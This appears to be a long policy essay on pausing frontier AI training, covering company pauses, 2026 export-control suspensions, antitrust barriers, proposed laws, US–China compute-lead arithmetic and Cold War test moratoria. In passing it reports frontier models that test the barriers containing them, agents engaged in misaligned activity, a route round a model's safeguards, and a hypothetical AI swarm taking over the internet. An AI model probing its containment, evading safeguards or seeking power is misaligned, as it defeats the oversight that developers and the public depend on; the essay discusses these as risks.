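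According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the barriers that contain them. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. The company also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

These pauses show that a developer can halt its most advanced work, change its safeguards and start again within weeks. During its current delay, Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to The Straits Times, and it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 people to alignment, security and safeguards, including several of its most senior leaders in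 capabilities research.

A national pause would raise problems that neither company has faced. OpenAI had no reason to cheat on a pause it had chosen, but a company that thought the government was mistaken would look for gaps in the rules. Researchers and chip owners can put up with two weeks of disruption, but during a year-long pause some researchers might move abroad and owners would want to use their chips for other things. OpenAI also had a specific fault to fix, whereas if the fear is that nobody knows how to control much more capable systems, the government would have no single repair to wait for before ending the pause.

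Stopping the work itself would be the easy part of a pause, because a developer with a system like OpenAI's could obey a government order almost at once, if the government had the authority to give one.

### Export controls and the summer's suspensions

The US government came closest to giving such an order on 12 June 2026, when Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department telling it to deny all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to switch both models off for every customer to comply. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the company could not reliably sort its users by nationality.

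The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way round Fable's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the method had exposed a few minor, known weaknesses that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also find. Anthropic argued that if such a finding justified a recall, no frontier developer could release a new model.

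The restrictions lasted 18 days, until Commerce lifted them on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Officials also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 that summer by making the company stagger its release.

Neither measure stopped training. Anthropic's other models stayed available, and the order did not forbid the company from building a successor. Barring foreign employees from the two models may have slowed some research as a side effect.

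Export law is a poor tool for stopping training. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require companies to get a licence before sending certain technology abroad. The department can impose this requirement on one company immediately, through a private notice called an "is informed" letter. According to Just Security, it has regularly sent such letters to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export. But an American company that trains even a dangerous model in the United States, with American staff, isn't exporting anything.

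Even the power to restrict access was doubtful. Rozenshtein writes that this was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June. Commerce had cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, to exclude all foreigners. A customer who types a question and reads the answer never receives the model's weights or code, and under Commerce's own guidance, merely potential access to a technology does not count as a release.

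Commerce could argue that access to a model amounts to release because a rival can train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. But its rules on exports to foreigners inside the United States exclude compiled software, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order on similar grounds. In January, the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to the use of American technology from abroad, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover such use.

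The government has a stronger case for controlling model weights, which are the technology itself. An order limited to weights would not affect ordinary customers but could bar foreign researchers from the models they work on. It might therefore slow research, though crudely, and Rozenshtein warns that it could exclude some of the people needed to fix the problems that worried the government.

The R Street Institute, a think tank, objects that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. That seems too strong for a model that runs on its developer's own servers, since Anthropic cut off access worldwide within hours. The objection is stronger for models whose weights anyone can download.

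Emergency powers are no better suited to ordering a pause. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president restrict dealings in which foreigners have an interest, and the Treasury has used it to stop some cloud services to Russia. But the act exempts "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers. An existing emergency order on information technology deals with threats from imports. Harvard Law Review finds these powers an even shakier basis than export controls for cutting off foreign users. Using them to stop an American company from training a model would be harder still, because the government would have to show that a foreigner had an interest in the work.

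### Why companies cannot simply agree

If the government cannot order a halt, the companies could try to agree on one, much as state legislators urged in their September letter, but competition law makes this difficult. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade, and courts treat some of these as illegal *per se*, meaning they do not consider any justification. A standard example is an agreement between competitors to limit output, and a joint promise to stop developing and releasing products looks very much like one.

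Alaga and Schuett's scheme shows how much the legal risk depends on design. Testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to develop biological weapons. If a model fails, its developer stops training and selling it, restricts access to similar models already on the market and holds back related research. Other developers learn of the failure and stop similar work. The model's developer then isolates it, investigates and adds safeguards.

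Work resumes when the model meets a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the one that triggered the pause. Unlike a general moratorium, the scheme stops work only when testers find something dangerous. Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought developers should pause in that situation.

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains how antitrust law might treat the four versions of the scheme.

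| Version | Who checks compliance | Who decides when work resumes | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing, under public pressure | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers and the public | Each developer | Low, because the companies have no agreement |
| A pausing agreement between developers | The other developers, using contractual penalties | The developers together | High, because a court may see an illegal limit on output |
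| One auditor with a contract with each developer | The auditor | The auditor | Lower, but the companies still restrain one another |
| A legal requirement to test and pause | A regulator with power to impose fines | The regulator | Very low, because the companies are obeying the law |

Alaga and Schuett consider the shared auditor particularly promising, because it would check developers better than they would check themselves and seems more achievable than a new law. They also think that separate contracts with a third party could avoid antitrust problems, though they say they are not experts on the subject. Felstead is less confident about this, because one company's failed test would still reduce another's output. He adds that a duty to notify competitors, compliance checks and penalties for cheating would make a pause more effective, but would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement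 existed.

Safety may not be a defence either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead accepts that a court might be more sympathetic to a pause meant to prevent a catastrophe, but a company that joined one would still risk years of litigation and triple damages. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors. Clearer guidance would help, but it would not prevent state attorneys general from suing.

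A legal agreement could also fail in practice. A developer might choose to pay the contractual penalty and continue development. If several auditors ran different tests, a company that was behind might try to trigger a pause to catch up. Testers could also cause harm, since testing whether a model will seek power involves encouraging it to.

Bessent was therefore right that any company may slow down when it wants to, but companies that stop together face a legal obstacle that only the government can remove.

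### Laws that could stop training

Congress could deal with both problems in one statute. It could regulate training directly, and companies that obeyed the law would not be conspiring with one another. In his November essay, Amodei proposed five principles for a law covering only companies at or near the frontier. In Parekh's summary, such companies would have to:

- assess the risks whenever a frontier model starts training or enters internal use, and disclose serious incidents
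- let the government or licensed testers examine their models, with power to block both release and internal training
- admit outside evaluators
- observe the waiting period before using a much more capable model to improve the next one
- stop training or deploying models above set capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

The last principle comes closest to a conditional halt, though the condition is progress on safety, not what rivals do. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which Rozenshtein quotes, Amodei wanted the government to be able to block the deployment of a model that outside assessors had found unacceptably dangerous. By November he wanted that power to cover training as well.

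That would be a large power to give officials, and Anthropic's experience shows how they might misuse it. The company was already fighting the Pentagon in court over its blacklisting when the June order arrived, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. In his June essay, Amodei asked for safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. A good law would need published standards and a way to appeal, neither of which the Commerce letter offered.

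In its blueprint for a federal framework, OpenAI argues that decisions about frontier AI should be made through democratic processes and that the government already has many of the necessary building blocks. The White House has proposed a weaker framework. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, says it would override state AI laws without creating a new regulator. Congress had not enacted it by July. Amodei, by contrast, wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed.

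In the meantime the administration has relied on voluntary arrangements. Under an executive order of 2 June, developers can submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before release (Goryachev, 2026, *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*). The accord of 29 September, which six companies signed, is also voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described its terms as pressing ahead while the companies police themselves. The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, but even that would not limit the pace of development.

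Felstead wrote in June that nothing suggested a law requiring pauses was imminent, and that still seemed true in early December. On 30 November Amodei was still offering what he called an early outline of possible legislation. The Democratic majorities elected in November take over in January and may be more receptive. But Trump could veto a bill that limited training, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override him.

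## What a pause by one country does to its lead

If Congress limited training, American developers would slow down while Chinese developers carried on. The United States leads in two ways: its best models are some months ahead of China's, and its developers have several times as much compute. A pause would use up the lead in models but hardly reduce the lead in compute. People who disagree about whether the country can risk a pause are often thinking of different leads, some of the lead in models and others of the lead in compute.

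### Months ahead and chips ahead

Most recent estimates put American models between three and nine months ahead. In late November 2026, Parekh estimated the lead at three to six months, possibly as long as nine. Dan Wang's essay *America and China*, published by Freedom Frequency, puts it at six to nine months, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also gives nine as the upper limit. These figures are rough and mostly compare models that customers can use, but the models that matter most for automated research may be ones that developers keep to themselves.

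Estimates of the lead in compute, expressed as a ratio, also vary. Wang puts American capacity at roughly seven times China's. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* starts from about six to one, counting all the compute available to Chinese firms, and the research organisation Forethought uses nine to one.

Single sites are easier to measure than countries. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, uses satellite images of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. The cooling units on the roofs show how much heat the buildings can shed, and so how much power the computers inside can draw. Cottier and Bye then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips fill the racks.

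Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the Horinger data centre has computing power equivalent to about 81,000 H100s (the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a yardstick), with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much. Even at the top of the range for Horinger, Colossus 2 would be about eight times larger. The paper projects that Horinger will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, which would still leave it far behind.

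Comparing two sites does not give the overall ratio between two countries, since a country can spread its chips over many sites. But Cottier and Bye searched China's main data centre hubs and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, so it seems unlikely that China has an unnoticed site as large as Colossus.

The gap is wider in chip production. Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). The gap between the two countries' total compute is smaller because Chinese companies also use Nvidia chips, some of them smuggled or rented abroad. The American lead in compute therefore depends partly on American policy.

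America's lead in AI chips could last for years if Washington protects it. Epoch AI finds that Huawei's main constraint for now is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* expects China to make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if sanctions enforcement stays mediocre, and perhaps not until the late 2030s if it becomes strict. Selling American chips to China could quickly undo this lead. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029.

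### The case that America can afford to slow down

The most developed argument for pacing is based on the compute lead. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for Forethought, Parrack (2026) assumes that pacing would be good for safety and asks whether it would be tolerable for national security. A government might, for example, cap how much compute developers put into research while letting them keep selling and using AI. Parrack concludes that this would be tolerable for the United States because its real advantage is a lead of several years in compute.

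More compute lets a developer run more experiments side by side and employ more AI researchers. Research speeds up less than proportionally, because some experiments need the results of others. Parrack estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times the compute of a leading Chinese one, and that this may make its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. The American developer could then match its rival's speed with a fraction of its own chips. Or it could extend its lead by spending twice as much compute on research as its rival, and use the rest for safety and security.

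Compute also determines how many copies of a model a country can run. Parrack argues that even if Chinese models became as good as American ones, the United States could deploy about nine times as many AI workers, enough to put several AI defenders against every Chinese AI attacker. If China used half its compute for research and the United States used the same amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much left for everything else (8.5 units against 0.5, if China starts with one unit and the United States with nine). This assumes a single American effort. If four competing American developers each used half a unit, the ratio would still be 14 to 1.

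The number of AI workers a country has is an uncertain measure of its security, because an attacker who finds one unknown flaw can do damage before any number of defenders find it. Putting AI to use also takes more than chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that China is most likely to dominate in applications, because it is already much better at most advanced manufacturing. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks why people treat model capabilities as decisive and pay less attention to energy, engineering talent and alliances. These points weaken the grounds for Parrack's confidence in nine-to-one deployment, but they also weaken the case against pacing, because losing a few months of lead matters less if models are not decisive.

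Parrack also suggests that pacing might not slow a developer down, because haste causes setbacks. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months, and the company has notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents. This is the least convincing part of the case. On Parrack's own figures, halving a developer's research compute would slow it by nearly 30%, or about three and a half months of work a year, and avoiding accidents would probably recover only some of that.

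### How quickly a lead would shrink

The following calculation uses Parrack's figures, but the method and its simplifications are not Parrack's. Let v be the leader's research speed as a multiple of the rival's. Each month the rival makes one month of progress and the leader makes v months, measured at the rival's pace, so the lead changes by v − 1 months. A leader that stops completely (v = 0) loses a month of lead every month.

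On these figures, speed rises roughly with the square root of compute, since the square root of 3.5 is 1.87, close to Parrack's 1.9. Four times the chips would double the speed. If an American developer starts with 3.5 times the other developer's research compute and keeps a share f of it, its speed relative to the other developer's is v = √(3.5 × f).

| Share of research compute kept | Speed relative to the rival (v) | Change in the lead over a year | Time to lose a six-month lead |
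|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.87 | +10 months | never |
| 50% | 1.32 | +4 months | never |
| 29% | 1.00 | none | never |
| 20% | 0.84 | −2 months | 3 years |
| 10% | 0.59 | −5 months | 15 months |
| 0% | 0 | −12 months | 6 months |

A full stop and a deep slowdown have very different effects on a lead. A developer could give up half its research compute and still extend its lead over its rival, and if it kept about 29%, the lead would stay the same. Even a developer that kept only a tenth would take more than a year to lose a six-month lead.

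The 29% is one divided by 3.5, the point at which both developers spend the same amount of compute on research. It does not depend on the square root, because two equally good teams with equal compute should move at equal speed under any rule. The square root affects only how fast the lead grows above that point or shrinks below it.

The ratio of 3.5 therefore matters most, and outsiders cannot know it precisely. It also has to be a ratio of research compute, because two companies with the same number of chips may divide them very differently between research and serving customers. If the true ratio were 2, the American developer would have to keep using half its research compute to avoid losing ground. Parrack's option of using twice as much as the Chinese developer would take about 57% of the American developer's research compute, and it would hold the lead even if the Chinese developer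 had double the estimated amount.

### Why the lead has not already grown

The first row of the table does not fit recent history. If American developers working at full speed gained ten months a year, they would be well over a year ahead by now, yet Parekh describes Chinese companies staying close behind for two years. Perhaps the ratio between the leading developers used to be smaller, or Chinese teams get more out of each chip. But Astral Codex Ten found no strong evidence in the DeepSeek and Kimi K2 models that Chinese teams are more efficient, and suggested that most advances in one country quickly spread to the other or are stolen by it.

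Leaks of this kind change how a slowdown would affect the lead. Suppose that the rival makes its own progress and also closes 8% of the remaining gap each month by reading published papers, hiring staff, distilling American models and stealing secrets. If the American developer worked at full speed, the lead would settle at six months, which is roughly what people observe. If the developer then halved its research compute, the lead would shrink towards about three months and stay there, rather than grow by four months a year.

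But leaks also make a full stop less damaging to the lead. A rival that relies partly on copying slows down when there is less left to copy, so in this version it would need about eight months to draw level instead of six. *America First*, written after the Chinese company Moonshot released a new model, makes a similar argument without calculations. It calls it very plausible that pacing American capabilities would also slow the progress of open models from the rest of the world.

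The claim that America could slow down a great deal and still pull away is therefore probably wrong, at least until its developers are much better at keeping secrets. The more modest claim that America would keep some of its lead if it paced development still holds. Parrack accepts that leaks matter, calling the lead "functionally illusory" if China can take most of it overnight by distillation or theft, and treats the time to improve security as one of the main benefits of pacing.

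### More chips for the rival

Smuggling and renting chips also reduce how much America can slow down and still keep its lead. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) puts the value of restricted Nvidia chips now in Chinese hands at $10 billion. Renting chips abroad was legal. In *China's Great AI Migration*, the Chinese business site Huxiu (2026) describes four Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with 15 hard drives in each suitcase, carrying 80 terabytes of data to servers their employer had rented there. Companies later did the same work remotely. Huxiu cites an estimate that Chinese companies could access about a million H100-equivalents this way, three quarters of them in South-East Asia.

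In November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to close this route. After a grace period that ends around February 2027, foreign data centres will need a licence to supply a Chinese company with more computing power than about 750 H100s provide. The route had supplied as much as a quarter of Chinese companies' computing power, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *New Rule Just Gave America the Edge Over China in AI* (2026). If the nine-to-one ratio counts rented chips, losing a quarter of China's computing power would raise it to twelve to one.

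In Rhodium Group's model, strong enforcement against rental and smuggling, along with an end to H200 exports, would double the national gap from six to one to twelve to one in 2027. If Trump instead made deals that let Chinese firms rent compute from the big American cloud companies, and China expanded its own chip production, the gap could narrow to three to one by 2030. If the gap between leading developers changed in the same proportion, an American developer would need 14% of its research compute to hold its lead in the first case and 57% in the second.

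Export policy may matter more for the lead than safety policy. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* summarises the Astral Codex Ten essay as finding that safety rules would add at most 1–2% to the cost of training, while export policy could put the American compute advantage anywhere between 1.7 to 1 and 30 to 1. A pacing rule would cost far more than a testing requirement, but the comparison still shows that opposing any slowdown because of China is inconsistent with selling China the chips.

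Jensen Huang of Nvidia and others reply that tighter controls would hasten China's move to its own chips and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American ones. That may be right over a decade, but a pause of a year or two would end before Chinese factories could replace the chips the controls had kept out, so the short-term effect matters more here. Rhodium Group expects Washington to carry on without committing to either approach.

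Beijing could also get more out of its chips by pooling them. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute when America cannot. If America had nine times China's compute, an American developer with a fifth of its country's total would have 1.8 times as much as the whole of China, and could hold its lead with 56% of its research compute. A developer with a ninth would have no room to slow down. China has not yet created a central project, but a long American pause would give it more reason to try. Pooling would take chips away from the customers of Chinese companies, some of which are already short of compute. Huxiu reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers after releasing its K3 model because it lacked compute.

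### Research that speeds itself up

Parrack's estimate of 1.9 applies to developers with equally capable models. Once models do much of the research, the developer with the better model also works faster, so its lead grows. A developer that gives up its lead therefore loses research speed as well as time. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* describes the extreme case, in which AI improves itself so fast that a six-month lead could become overwhelming almost overnight. The essay expresses doubt that this will happen while compute is often the limiting resource.

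Rhodium Group calls this the fundamental question about export controls, and it matters just as much for a pause. Fist, Khan and colleagues find good evidence in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that AI research is heading towards full automation, but they are less sure how that would affect the speed of progress. If compute remains the limit, automation should help the country with more of it, because automated researchers need chips to run on and more chips for their experiments. America could then lose its lead over China during a pause and still regain it later. If a better model can make up for a shortage of chips, the first country past some threshold might stay ahead permanently, and the table would be a poor guide to any pause that let China reach that threshold first.

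The first possibility seems more likely at present. That does not justify a government letting its lead fall to zero, because it could resume work while still a few months ahead.

### When the pause ends

A country that has lost its lead can rebuild it, as long as it still has more compute. In the first version of the arithmetic, an American developer that started level and worked at full speed would need about seven months to get six months ahead again. With leaks, it would recover about half of its old lead in nine months. During that time the two countries would be nearly level, which is when Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts the least caution.

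A country might regain some of the lost progress as soon as its pause ends, because a ban on large training runs does not stop companies from building data centres or thinking of better methods. If a developer's compute doubled during a year's pause, its first training run afterwards could be twice as large as was possible before, and would use a year's worth of new ideas. That would help the country recover its lead, but it could also produce a sudden jump in ability, with no intermediate models for safety researchers to learn from. The rival would see the jump coming and might hurry to get further ahead before it happened.

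A government could reduce this problem by ending a pause in stages, raising the permitted size of a training run every few months. Pacing mostly avoids it because new models still arrive, but more slowly. Stopping data centre construction as well would prevent the build-up of unused capacity, but the country would give up the lead in compute that lets it slow down without falling behind.

Even a pause that allowed construction could weaken the compute lead if it lasted long enough. American developers pay for chips with revenue and investment, both of which depend partly on better models. Wang points out that their higher revenue also attracts talented engineers, including many from China. Six months without a new model would probably do little harm to the compute lead, but several years could make it much smaller.

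### Spending the lead early or late

One objection to pausing now is that a lead of a few months is short, and a pause would waste time needed later. *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, argues that every month of lead will matter for safety, and that the greatest risks come from a tight race in which everyone throws caution aside. A country that believes this should build up its lead and use it when its models become truly dangerous.

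Suppose that China will reach a dangerous level of AI capability in 24 months without any help, and that America is six months ahead. If nothing leaks, an American slowdown cannot change China's date, only how America divides the 24 months between development and a pause. At full speed, American developers would reach the dangerous level in just under ten months and could then pause for 14 months, with the most informative models available to study. If they slowed down to keep their lead at six months, they would reach that level after 18 months and could pause for six.

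Saving the lead for later looks better in this example if safety researchers learn most from the most capable models, which is why Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little. But racing would put dangerous models inside American companies more than eight months sooner, before those companies had learned to control or guard them. If methods leak, racing would also give China such models sooner. Saving the lead works only if developers recognise the dangerous stage and then stop for more than a year, when their models have become most valuable. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause unilaterally, which suggests that stopping would be hard.

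A country also cannot be sure that its lead will last. If the rival has to go through every stage of development by itself, a six-month lead provides six months wherever the leader stops. But if the rival steals a model that makes its research five times faster, it could cover six months of ordinary progress in about five weeks. Saving the lead for later is therefore risky unless the models are secured first, which is a good reason to do some of the slowing down early. An early slowdown that gives companies time to improve their security makes the remaining months of the lead worth more.

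Lifland doubts that America's lead is long enough for the timing of a slowdown to matter much. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than any lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America was serious, and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Only if that failed and China seemed determined to race would he resume, as slowly as possible without losing, while looking for ways to slow China down. In the table's terms, this means stopping for a few months and then keeping v close to 1. America would still be ahead after the initial pause if the pause were shorter than its lead, but little of that lead would remain if the talks failed late.

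Amodei rejects a complete stop because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, but he wants developers to slow down at "this most treacherous stretch of the journey". He proposes slowing down at home, keeping export controls in place so that China cannot use the time to catch up, and seeking cooperation with China on safety. Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot just stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He also questions the assumption that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength.

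Whether Amodei's plan could gain the extra year or two he hopes for depends on how close the danger is. If a swarm that could take over the internet is nine months away at full speed, the middle of his range, and we again assume a six-month lead and Parrack's ratio of 3.5, China would need about 23 months to get there alone. America could then delay its own arrival by about 14 months before China overtook it, or by about a year after allowing for leaks at 8% a month. America could therefore get the lower end of what Amodei wants by acting alone, but it would use up its whole lead. A second year would require China to slow down too.

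## Earlier cases of one state stopping first

If America slowed down first, China might follow, or it might use the time to catch up. During the Cold War, governments stopped a weapons activity several times before they had any binding agreement with their rivals. When the Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing in 1958, the United States and Britain joined it after seven months. When the United States suspended atmospheric nuclear tests in 1963, the Soviet Union signed a test ban treaty within eight weeks. After the United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them but secretly broke it. When the Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing again in 1985, the United States kept testing.

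### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

Nuclear tests show designers whether a weapon works, so a state that stops testing keeps the weapons it has but finds it harder to develop new ones. Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain set off 231 nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a history based on declassified documents. Radioactive fallout from the tests alarmed people around the world.

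At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping nuclear tests. Its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, gave public health as the reason in a message reported in Papers Past's *End of Nuclear Tests*, and said he would be free to resume if other powers kept testing. State Department analysts suspected that he also saw a ban as a way to keep more countries from getting the bomb while giving up little himself. The Soviet Union certainly sacrificed little by stopping when it did. Eisenhower (1958), in *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev*, complained that it had just finished tests "of unprecedented intensity", while the United States was about to start a series it had announced long before.

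The Americans went ahead with that series, but the Soviet announcement put them under strong political pressure to stop. Two pieces of scientific advice made stopping easier. A group led by the physicist Hans Bethe expected the United States to be ahead in nearly every weight class of weapon by the end of the year, so a freeze would preserve an American advantage. That summer, experts from both sides met in Geneva and agreed that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton (equivalent to 1,000 tons of TNT) and 90% of underground ones down to five. The next day, in his *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* (1958), Eisenhower offered to stop for a year once negotiations began on 31 October, provided that the Soviet Union did not resume testing.

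All three powers hurried to test before the deadline, so the Soviet Union's solitary halt lasted about six months. The Soviets tested twice more after the deadline, on 1 and 3 November, according to a document published by the human rights group ICAAD. Eisenhower said in his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958) that this released him from his offer, but he would keep to it for the time being. His restraint worked, and none of the three powers is known to have tested again for almost three years.

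The Americans and Soviets failed to turn the moratorium into a treaty mainly because they could not agree on inspection. The Americans wanted to visit the sites of suspicious tremors to find out whether earthquakes or tests had caused them, and the Soviets wanted a veto over such visits. In January 1959 the United States made agreement harder by announcing new data that seemed to show underground tests were much harder to identify than the Geneva experts had thought. Air Force analysts had overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, but their work was so secret that nobody found the error for several years. The two sides were nevertheless close to a deal in May 1960, when the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane.

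Weapons research continued throughout the moratorium. At the end of 1959, in his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, Eisenhower declared himself free to resume testing, but promised to announce any test in advance and said that laboratory work would continue. The Soviets gave much less notice when they resumed testing on 1 September 1961. According to a record in *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*, Herbert Scoville of the CIA told colleagues that the Soviets had probably been preparing the logistics since the spring and had obviously pursued design work vigorously since 1958.

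American intelligence analysts explained the decision a few days later in the State Department's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961). They thought the Soviet military increasingly needed tests, above all for missile defences, and that Moscow wanted to look tough in the crisis over West Berlin. Moscow had probably expected the Americans to resume first and take the blame. They could not rule out secret Soviet tests during the moratorium.

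By the end of October the Soviets had exploded bombs estimated at 30 and 50 megatons, according to a chronology from ICAAD. Kennedy resumed underground testing within weeks, and the two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. The moratorium had stopped explosions but not preparation, so both sides had new designs ready to test. AI developers would be in a similar position after a pause that stopped training runs but allowed research.

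### Kennedy's pledge

On 10 June 1963, Kennedy promised in a speech at American University in Washington that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states refrained. Neither superpower had tested in the atmosphere since the previous year, and he kept the right to test underground. His military chiefs still objected to any limit, arguing that the country needed tests "in all environments" to stay ahead.

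Kennedy mainly wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. He feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and he worried most about China. Khrushchev called the speech the best by any president since Roosevelt. On 5 August, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space.

The pledge was only one reason for this success. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments the previous autumn, and their leaders had been writing to each other secretly. The United States had already suggested a partial ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962. The change came from Khrushchev, who had rejected the idea until late spring but now accepted it.

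The partial ban also avoided the dispute over inspections, because it didn't cover the underground tests that inspectors would have had to investigate. Kennedy would consider as few as five or six inspections a year for a complete ban, and Khrushchev had offered two or three. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". A state that is behind may therefore refuse inspection even if it doesn't plan to cheat.

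The treaty ended atmospheric testing by the superpowers, which benefited public health, but it did much less to slow the arms race. Burr and Montford conclude that it made new weapons easier to develop by making underground tests routine. China and France refused to sign. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964 and conducted 22 more atmospheric tests by 1980, and France conducted 50 in the South Pacific.

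### Nixon and biological weapons

In November 1969 Richard Nixon gave up a whole class of weapon, going further than either test moratorium. According to the text of his statement in the Meselson Archive, the United States would renounce all biological warfare and limit its research to defensive work such as immunisation. He asked the Defense Department how to dispose of its existing stocks, and he did not make any of this conditional on Soviet action.

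When Nixon gave up biological weapons, he apparently gave up what the armed forces could most easily spare. His advisers saw little military use for these weapons, which acted slowly and unpredictably. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and its research into biological weapons risked showing poorer states how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Under the State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, which records Nixon's decision, the United States kept chemical weapons for deterrence and retaliation.

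When Nixon renounced biological weapons, he could see little of what the Soviet Union was doing. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, but the treaty provided for no inspections. Moscow then built a much larger secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the authorities blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how big the programme was only after one of its senior scientists defected in 1989. Ken Alibek, another defector who had helped to run it, later recalled that he and his colleagues had thought Nixon's renunciation was a trick.

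The American halt has lasted and led to a treaty, but it did not restrain the rival that mattered most. The United States could tolerate this because its nuclear weapons still deterred an attack. A country that had paused AI might have no other deterrent to fall back on if its rival cheated.

### Gorbachev's nineteen months

In 1985, Mikhail Gorbachev tried to repeat the Soviet move of 1958. He announced that the Soviet Union would stop all nuclear explosions on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. The halt would last until January, and longer if the Americans stopped too. He wanted to "set a good example" and prepare the way for a complete ban. The Soviet envoy to the United Nations circulated his statement in *Letter dated 30 July 1985 from the Acting Permanent Representative* (Safronchuk, 1985).

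Ronald Reagan refused to join the Soviet moratorium on nuclear tests. He said that the United States was behind in perfecting advanced weapons and could stop testing only after catching up, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Reagan not ready yet*. In December the White House said that testing kept the American deterrent credible, and cited the Soviet resumption of testing in 1961 as proof that nobody could count on a moratorium (Reagan Library, 1985). American officials also said that a moratorium would be difficult to verify and that they needed tests to develop Reagan's missile defence system, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1*.

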